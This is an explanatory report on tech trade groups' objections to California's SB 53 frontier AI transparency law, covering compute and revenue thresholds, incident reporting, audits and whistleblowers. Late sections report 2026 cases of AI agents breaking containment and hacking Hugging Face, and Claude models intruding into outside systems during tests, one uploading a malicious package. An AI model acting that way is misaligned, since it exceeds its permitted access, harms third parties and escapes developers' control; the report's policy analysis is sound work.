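# Tech industry trade groups' opposition to California's SB 53

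## What SB 53 requires and which trade groups opposed it

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

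Nine business and technology associations objected to SB 53 while it was before the Legislature. Five opposed it outright. The other four took the formal position "oppose unless amended", which means that a group opposes the bill as written but will drop its opposition if legislators make the changes it names. Three of those four, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, sent legislators joint letters that contain the most detailed case against the bill.

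### The law as signed

Whether SB 53 covers a developer depends first on how much computing went into training its model. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (usually called FLOPs, or floating-point operations). The count includes the original training run and any later training that adjusts the model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

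Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

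| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, a way to make contact | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | The same |
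| Risk from models used inside the company | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law centres on the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it would treat a model as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and its protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch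 approach" in its September analysis of the bill. The state can penalise a company for violating its own framework.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law lists four kinds, three of which require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members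 of the public can submit reports. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary every year, beginning on 1 January 2027.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

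Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law without risking this fine.

The trade groups focused less on the remaining provisions. The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. The law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but only if the Legislature provides the money.

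### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt to regulate large AI models. His first, SB 1047 of 2024, applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and it went well beyond disclosure. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and yearly outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these rules, and fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

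In September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other associations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Four of the signatories, CCIA, TechNet, the Insights Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53 a year later. The signatories' main objection to SB 1047 was that a developer could be held liable for harm done with a model that a stranger had altered years later. They compared this to making an engine designer guarantee every vehicle anyone might build around the engine. They wrote that there was "no fixing this bill", but told Newsom they would support a California order or bill the following year along the lines of the White House's executive order and voluntary commitments on AI. SB 53 is much closer to those voluntary commitments than SB 1047 was.

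Newsom vetoed SB 1047 later that month. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence.

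He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report was meant as a policy framework and endorsed no particular bill. It recommended more openness about developers' safety practices, an incident reporting system, stronger whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. It also advised lawmakers on how to decide which models and companies a rule should cover. Supporters of SB 53 presented the bill as the report put into law, while the coalition cited the report against the bill, listing where the two diverged.

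Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), before the Working Group reported. The vote was 37 to 0. Three later versions matter for reading the trade groups' letters, since each letter answers a particular text:

- **8 July.** The bill covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. It required a published safety and security protocol "in specific detail" and left the size of the fines blank.
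- **16 July.** In its July analysis, the same Assembly committee (2025) set out changes that Wiener had accepted. They limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, filled in the fines and added yearly independent audits from 2030.
- **5 September.** The audits went, the revenue line rose to $500 million, and the bill gained its present two tiers. The committee said that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns".

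The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. The Senate, which had approved the spring version with no votes against, accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. When Newsom signed the bill, the three leaders of the Working Group wrote in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Their approval of the law's direction does not settle the coalition's specific complaints, and the final text lacks the independent checks that their report had recommended.

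### The groups and their positions

For its 11 September 2025 hearing, the committee published the positions each group had on file. Three of the nine groups are not on the committee's July list.

| Group | Whom it represents | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies | Oppose | Oppose |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Silicon Valley employers | Oppose | Oppose |
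| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | Makers of business software | Not listed | Oppose |
| Consumer Technology Association (CTA) | Consumer electronics and technology companies | Not listed | Oppose |
| Los Angeles County Business Federation (BizFed) | Business groups and employers in Los Angeles County | Not listed | Oppose |
| CalChamber | Employers across all industries in the state | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
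| CCIA | Computer, communications and internet companies | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Technology executives and their companies | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| Insights Association | Market research and data analytics firms | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |

The coalition includes different kinds of groups. CalChamber is a general business lobby. Most of its members will never train an AI model, though many buy models or build on them. CCIA and TechNet are technology associations that work in Washington and state capitals. Chamber of Progress also represents technology companies but presents itself as politically progressive. In its letter against SB 53, it described its aim as "a more inclusive society" in which everyone benefits from new technology.

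The committee cautioned that some groups on its September list might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before. This clearly applies to the Business Software Alliance (2025), which sent its letter on 21 August. One of its five main objections concerns the third-party audits that Wiener removed two weeks later, so the letter is better evidence of what BSA thought of the August bill than of what it thought of the bill that passed. The coalition, however, wrote again after 5 September. It discussed the new text point by point and thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements", but did not withdraw its opposition.

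### Disagreement within the industry

Not every developer covered by the law shared the trade groups' opposition. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed and was the first major AI developer to do so, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. After the signing, a Meta spokesperson told KQED that the company supports balanced regulation and that the law is "a positive step in that direction". That statement is friendlier than anything the trade groups wrote, but it does not show that Meta wanted the bill to pass.

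The positions of OpenAI and Microsoft are less clear. Both are among the 40 members that the Business Software Alliance named in a footnote to its letter. Most of the others, such as Adobe, Dropbox and Zoom, are known for software rather than for training frontier models. Being listed doesn't establish that either company opposed SB 53, because an association can take a position that some members dislike or never discussed. Still, an association with at least one leading frontier developer among its members lobbied against the bill, while another leading developer lobbied for it.

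In a heading in its July letter, which the committee reprinted at length, the coalition acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" and urged legislators to take them seriously to avoid giving anyone a competitive advantage. The coalition did not say which companies disagreed, or about what.

The supporters' main argument was also about competition. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, and many labour, child-safety and AI-safety organisations joined them. They noted that the leading developers already published safety frameworks and reports on new models voluntarily. The Secure AI Project called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". But companies can drop voluntary practices. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that without the bill, developers of ever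 more powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". If all of them must disclose, none can gain a competitive advantage by disclosing less. The Legislature adopted much of this reasoning in the law's opening findings, where it credited the major developers with publishing frameworks voluntarily but added that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

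## The objection that the law covers developers by size and not by risk

The coalition's first complaint in both of its letters was that SB 53 selects developers by size and ignores how dangerous their models are. In July it argued that this made the bill both too broad and too narrow. The developer of a large, harmless model would be covered and would have to justify leaving that model out of its safety protocol, while a small company with a dangerous model would have no obligations under the bill. The coalition's example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that it described as a small developer with models about as capable as those of large developers.

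"Size" here means both the computing used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trains it. The arguments against the two measures differ, and the coalition had a stronger case against the computing measure.

### Computing as a proxy for danger

The coalition objected that a count of computing operations does not measure what a model can do, and that any fixed number soon goes out of date, requiring the Legislature to change the law again. The coalition cited the Working Group, which had concluded that computing thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, work best as "an initial filter" for finding developers who may need closer scrutiny. The Working Group had also written that computing may still be the most attractive cost-based measure, because dataset size and spending are hard to compare between developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection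 quoted both parts of that passage in July.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended using compute as a first filter to detect models that might be risky, then using evaluations and risk assessments to decide what safeguards they need. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. SB 53 works roughly this way. A large developer whose model crosses 10^26 operations must publish a framework in which it sets its own capability thresholds, but crossing that line doesn't limit what it may build or release. A model below 10^26 never reaches the second stage, so the filter fails if such a model is dangerous.

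Counting operations lets a developer know before training starts whether the rules will apply, while it can measure capabilities only once it has a model to test. The coalition suggested that the bill could anticipate future national or international benchmarks for capabilities, but it did not name a test that legislators could have used in 2025.

Two other groups wanted the law to move further away from a size-based test. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) argued that California should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind those uses. The same model might support a hospital or a power company, or help someone invent a recipe, and BSA said each use calls for different precautions. It added that business customers often have their own security experts and governance policies, unlike a person using a chatbot at home. Chamber of Progress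 asked for a threshold based on capabilities, deployment context and specific uses.

A rule based on how a system is used makes sense for one that helps make medical decisions, but it fits the harms in SB 53 less well. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon may use the same general assistant that drafts emails, and a model can escape its developer's control before any customer has used it. Chamber of Progress's request to consider capabilities fits the bill's purpose better, though it raises the same problem of when and how to measure them.

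### The revenue test

The bill of 8 July had no revenue test, so the coalition's complaint that month about developer size was in effect a complaint about using computing power as the measure. When the committee introduced the $100 million revenue threshold of 16 July, it quoted the Working Group's doubts about that measure and said the new threshold would spare smaller startups. It also noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its transparency proposal.

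The Working Group had advised against this kind of remedy. In a passage that the coalition quoted in September, it warned that thresholds based on general properties of a company could miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 is unlikely to cover those huge companies, because a company must also cross the 10^26 computing threshold. The law could miss small developers, but DeepSeek is a weak example for the coalition's case against the revenue test. If a company builds a capable model with much less computing, the 10^26 threshold already excludes it, so abolishing the revenue test would not bring it under the law.

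The coalition complained that the bill left out small developers, but Chamber of Progress warned that the bill's protocols would be a heavy administrative burden for startups. Wiener could not satisfy both groups. On 5 September the revenue threshold rose to $500 million, which went against the coalition's argument and gave Chamber of Progress some of what it wanted.

The same amendments, however, moved the bill slightly towards the coalition's position. Under the 16 July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, regardless of how much computing it used. The September version added a lower tier that gave every frontier developer some basic duties. The coalition's September letter, which the committee reprinted, described the bill as covering models above 10^26 operations "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. That was true of the framework,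 the risk summaries and the fines, but not of the basic duties.

Two groups criticised a compute-cost threshold that the bill did not contain. Chamber of Progress attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in its letter on the July amendments. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) objected to "measuring compute capability by cost" in its 12 August letter to Newsom. The July and August versions measured compute in operations, and the $100 million in the August version referred to annual revenue. SB 1047 had a $100 million training-cost test. Chamber of Progress cited the July text's section numbers elsewhere in its letter, so its passage on cost may be left over from comments on an earlier draft.

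It is uncertain how many companies the final thresholds cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that count, since the law covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, such a model. Brookings also reports that critics worry companies might stay just below either threshold to avoid the rules.

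### Who can change the thresholds

The Legislature partly answered the size objection in a finding in the final text (GovBuddy's copy), where it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may call for more legislation.

The July version of the bill had a faster way to change which companies it covered. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined by regulation the term "large developer", which the bill used for a covered company, as long as the definition stayed limited to well-resourced companies at the frontier. If he found that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the Legislature a proposal rather than extend the rules to them himself.

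The coalition objected that this gave too much power to an office without technical expertise. It also objected that the power was too narrow, because the Attorney General could respond to new evidence only if it concerned large companies. The coalition exaggerated in calling the authority "unfettered," given those limits and the factors the Attorney General had to consider. But it correctly read the updates as optional, since the bill said the Attorney General "may" adopt them, while the committee's analysis described them as mandatory.

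The objection succeeded, and the 5 September text replaced the rulemaking power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology to the Legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, international standards, how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify that. The committee noted that the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities. Any recommendation takes effect only if the Legislature passes a bill.

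This victory was at odds with the coalition's warning that a computing threshold would soon be obsolete and the law would have to change again. The coalition had helped remove the only way to change the threshold without a new law. The European Union's AI Act, which the Working Group cited as an example, is more flexible. It presumes that models trained with 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but it also lets the regulator consider other measures, such as capability tests and the number of users, and allows a scientific panel to flag models that the numerical criteria miss.

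The September amendments also dropped the Attorney General's duty to report on risky smaller developers. The department's yearly review is meant to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on well-resourced companies, so no agency now has a specific duty to report on the small developers that the coalition said the bill overlooked.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The July bill defined "catastrophic risk" by the scale of the harm and by whether a "dangerous capability" of the model was involved, and it used a third term, "critical safety incident". The coalition called the three terms overlapping and confusing. It also said it was contradictory to count harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", because harm spread over a long scheme is not one incident.

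| Part of the definition | 8 July | 16 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | The same | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists in one | The same | Model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Limited human intervention | The same | No meaningful human oversight |
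| Information already public | Counts | Counts | Excluded if available in similar form outside foundation models |

The coalition's most important request was that the definition follow the Working Group's "marginal risk" standard, a test of whether foundation models create risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technology, such as search engines. The committee quoted the same sentence and argued that the bill already met the standard, since a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens but a frontier model can guide them through making one.

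Under the July wording, the coalition had the stronger argument about cyberattacks. Plenty of ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack", and criminals caused serious damage with ransomware long before frontier models existed. The September text fixed much of the problem. It merged "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk, dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" and required the model to carry out an attack itself. It also excluded lawful federal activity and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

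The exclusion for public information comes closest to a marginal-risk test, because it depends on whether someone could have found the same material elsewhere. That comparison does not apply to every harm, and autonomous theft or extortion on a large enough scale still counts under the definition, although the coalition had asked Wiener to leave out blackmail and theft by deception. The September letter had no separate section on the definition, which suggests that the changes addressed most of the coalition's concern.

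The complaints about vagueness were more mixed. Chamber of Progress wrote that the July definition lacked clear and objective thresholds and quoted it as covering models "materially likely" to cause harm. But the definition had numerical thresholds for deaths and damage, and its actual wording was "foreseeable and material risk". BSA argued more carefully, about the amended August version, that a developer can count deaths after a disaster but cannot easily tell beforehand whether its model would "materially contribute" to one. The final law kept that phrase and the idea of a model "evading" control, and it defines neither. It reduces the problem by letting each large developer set its own thresholds, but developers still need to interpret the definition when they make public statements about catastrophic risk or decide whether to report an incident.

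### Models that other companies have altered

Many companies adapt models that someone else built, for example by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on the company's own data. If the developer has published the model's weights, they can do this without asking. In July the coalition argued that the original developer should not be responsible for these changes and could not report incidents in systems it did not control. In September the coalition asked for a plain statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified.

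SB 53 was signed without the requested change. Two weeks later, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) repeated the request almost word for word. The criticism of the law's wording is correct, because SB 53 requires developers to report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models but does not explain whether a copy altered by someone else still counts as theirs.

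This matters less under SB 53 than under SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to liability for harm. The likely duty under SB 53 is to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that never learns of an incident has not missed the deadline. The coalition's wording would also have created a gap in reporting. On the natural reading, a company that only fine-tunes another company's model is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. If the original developer's duties ended once the model was substantially modified, nobody would have to report an incident involving the modified model.

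### The 10^26 line in 2026

Evidence now supports the coalition's prediction that the threshold would quickly become outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that advanced the frontier and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

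Whether those models fall outside the law depends on which computing counts toward the threshold. The statute counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the total as cumulative. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. That total also counts toward any later version built on the model. The statute does not mention computing used for a separate, larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one.

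In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. If the figure also carries forward the computing from earlier models, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for them or apply its framework to them, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving them. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already fallen out of scope because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

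This does not put Anthropic outside the law, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter in the same LessWrong thread pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more compute. The whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, so covered employees can report dangers even from a model below the threshold.

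The disclosure also does not show how many models from other companies fall outside the rule. Developers usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. This secrecy is a separate problem for a rule based on those figures, because the public cannot tell which models it covers.

The evidence supports the coalition's case against the computing threshold much more than its case against the revenue test. Anthropic, one of the largest developers in the industry, made these capable models, which fell below the computing threshold because it trained them efficiently. Removing the revenue test would not make the law cover them, but lowering the computing threshold might. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, even though McCandlish expects the change to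 affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

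## Objections to the cost of compliance, and the amendments the groups won

The trade groups also objected to the work the bill would create for the developers it covered, and had more success with this than with their complaint about size. On 5 September 2025 Wiener dropped the outside audits, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and let companies send their most sensitive risk assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

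How much of this the groups caused is less clear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the changes to opposition concerns in general and did not match any of them to a particular letter. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, described the law as weakened after tech industry lobbying, but did not establish whether the lobbying was the cause. The table compares the groups' requests with the bill after the July amendments and the law as signed.

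| Request | Text before 5 September 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish less detail about safety practices | Protocol "in specific detail" | Framework describing the developer's approach |
| Stop requiring reasons for redactions | Reasons required | Reasons required |
| Keep security-sensitive material private | Developers publish risk assessments of internal use | Developers send summaries to Cal OES in confidence |
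| Accept model cards in place of a new report | Separate transparency report | A model card or system card with the required content is enough |
| Penalise only intentional or reckless false statements | No intent standard | Exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Flexible deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, with amended reports allowed |
| Fewer reportable incidents | Any unauthorised access to model weights | Only access that results in death or injury |
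| No third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Do not define contractors as employees | Contractors defined as employees | Contractors not covered |
| Rely on existing whistleblower law | Separate rules for AI developers | Separate rules, covering fewer workers |
| At least 60 days to cure a violation | 30 days, for a first minor violation | None |
| Lower penalties for paperwork errors | Up to $10,000 for minor violations, up to $10 million for the worst | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |

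### Publishing safety practices

The July version of the bill required developers to publish how they protected unreleased model weights from theft. The coalition compared this to a bank posting online where its cameras are, what protocols its guards follow and how often it empties the vault. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) warned that a published protocol could become a "roadmap" for bad actors. The coalition also cited the Working Group's advice to handle details of specific vulnerabilities carefully and to give advance notice to the companies able to fix them.

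The bank comparison leaves out the bill's redaction clause. Even the July version let a developer redact anything that would endanger its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so it could have withheld the equivalent of a bank's camera locations. The developer had to describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

The groups also objected to having to explain redactions. Chamber of Progress argued that the explanation alone might expose a weakness, and in September the coalition said it would be better not to require disclosure of confidential information at all. But the clause, which remains in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires an explanation only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company need not give a reason that would help an attacker.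 Under the coalition's alternative, readers could not tell whether a redaction protects security or hides an embarrassing test result.

The coalition also worried, more practically, that publishing a safety measure might make a developer feel bound to it, even after the developer found a better one. The worry is reasonable because the state can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

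Wiener removed the words "in specific detail" in September. How much detail the law now requires is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces in implementing the law.

The coalition came closest to getting what it wanted on the reports that accompany new models. It had asked the state to accept model cards, which many developers already publish with new models, plus a high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside evaluators' role in them, and the signed law is close to that. Wiener also removed duties to explain the decision to release a model, to say how much access outside evaluators had, and to disclose whether the company could promptly shut down the copies it controlled. Removing the duty to report evaluators' access is a loss, because that information helps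 readers judge how much to rely on an evaluation.

Under the amended bill, developers would send Cal OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, rather than publish the assessments on their websites. The coalition still objected, calling reports every three months unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might break into the state's files. It did not mention that the law lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. The law also limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The coalition said the Working Group had warned against "this level of disclosure", but the passage it quoted concerns disclosing specific vulnerabilities and barely addresses confidential summaries for a public agency. Elsewhere in its report, the Working Group called oversight of internal testing critical.

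The coalition wanted liability only for false statements that were intentional or, at the least, reckless. The law instead exempts false statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless false claim about a model's safety can still break the law.

### Reporting incidents within 15 days

The coalition wanted flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then, though it did not object to 15 days as such. BSA asked whether the 15 days begin when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms it. BSA also said that staff would have to write reports while still dealing with the emergency.

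In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had worried that the 15-day deadline was too long. It noted that New York's bill set a shorter one, and Wiener agreed to add the 24-hour rule for imminent threats to life. The 15-day limit remained, but a developer has to report only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use, and it can file an amended report later. The coalition's September letter repeated its July complaint without mentioning amended reports, although the version of the bill it addressed allowed them.

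The statute still does not resolve BSA's question. The deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, so a company that takes this to mean confirming the incident could investigate for months before the deadline starts to run.

BSA also argued that the definition of an incident would flood the state with trivial reports. Its example was an employee who temporarily gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. The August text made this reportable because it covered any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights, regardless of the outcome. The signed law excludes it by covering such access only when it results in death or bodily injury.

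The amendment fixed BSA's example and went much further. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, this part of the definition would not require the developer to tell California until someone was hurt. Legislators could have excluded accidental or inconsequential access and kept theft. They kept a somewhat wider test in the whistleblower chapter, where unauthorised access also counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not create a duty to report.

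### The break-ins of 2026

The narrower definition mattered within a year. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, and the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic then described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

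None of the four kinds of reportable incident fits these cases well:

- **Access to model weights.** The models entered other organisations' systems. Nobody had to touch the weights of a frontier model, and the law would also require a death or injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the definition sets a high minimum of deaths, injuries or damage.
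- **Loss of control.** This arguably describes what happened. It counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

The second of these leaves some room for argument. BSA pointed out in August 2025 that the bill did not say whether "harm" from a catastrophic risk had to reach the thresholds in the definition or could be smaller, and the signed law uses the same words. On the more natural reading, a catastrophic risk has not materialised until the harm reaches those thresholds, and the state's position on the Hugging Face case is consistent with that.

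The August 2025 version of the bill was broader. It counted loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, so a break-in that corrupted data or software could have qualified. It also applied to all of a covered company's foundation models. The September amendments also added the limit to models above 10^26 operations, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed for leaving the Hugging Face incident out of scope. The August version had a fifth trigger as well, which required a report when a model first crossed a danger threshold that the developer had set. That report could have alerted the state to a model's hacking ability before any break-in.

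Wiener said it was a mistake to pass over SB 1047 for a narrower law, Pho reports. But Wiener's summer draft of SB 53 might have covered some of these incidents.

It is not publicly known whether any developer reported one of these incidents to Cal OES. The agency's page on the law does not include a count of reports received, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state considers the OpenAI case to be below the reporting threshold, but a company could still have reported voluntarily.

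BSA predicted too many reports, but the evidence so far points to too few. Ziosi and co-authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Working Group, who is now at Anthropic, conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Third-party audits

The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks. Under the July amendments, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether it had substantially followed its safety protocol and to identify any passages too unclear to check. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary.

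BSA called the audit market immature, saying that companies had few ways to choose a competent auditor and that auditors, unlike accountants, had no common standards. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) said in a letter that audits raised problems of feasibility, scope and privacy, and that adding them moved the bill in the wrong direction. CTA also called the audit ecosystem "immature" in that letter, but it was discussing SB 503, a separate bill on AI in health care.

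The committee had accepted that the market for AI auditors was immature, so the audit requirement would not have begun until 2030. It argued that demand from the law would help the market form, and it compared letting developers audit themselves to letting students grade their own exams. BSA replied that even 2030 might be too soon. Neither side could prove what the market would look like in five years, but a delayed start was a reasonable response to a market that did not yet exist, and legislators could have postponed it again.

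BSA's objection about confidentiality was stronger, since an auditor would need access to trade secrets and perhaps to the model itself. But BSA overstated the problem when it said that the summaries had no protection. The July amendments exempted the summaries from public-records requests and barred the Attorney General from including trade secrets in his annual report.

The signed law requires a large developer to say how it uses outside assessors and to what extent it used them for each model, but the developer can answer that it used none. Without an auditor, the state relies on the company's publications, members of the public or employees to learn whether the company is following its framework.

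### Whistleblowers

The coalition got a broader change on contractors than it requested in July. It had objected to a definition of "employee" that included contractors, because this might confuse who counts as an employee elsewhere in the law. It proposed a new term, "covered person", that would protect both employees and contractors. Wiener's September amendments instead removed contractors from the protections. The committee noted that this left out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its flaws).

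The amendments also limited the special protections to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The July bill had covered a developer's employees generally. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

In September the coalition asked for further changes, arguing that California should not write a whistleblower law for one industry when existing law already covered AI. It cited the state's general protections for workers who report illegal conduct, a section of the Labor Code on unsafe working conditions, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law mainly about corporate fraud. It said those laws are clear in scope because they are tied to illegal acts, whereas what counts as a "specific and substantial danger" is a matter of opinion.

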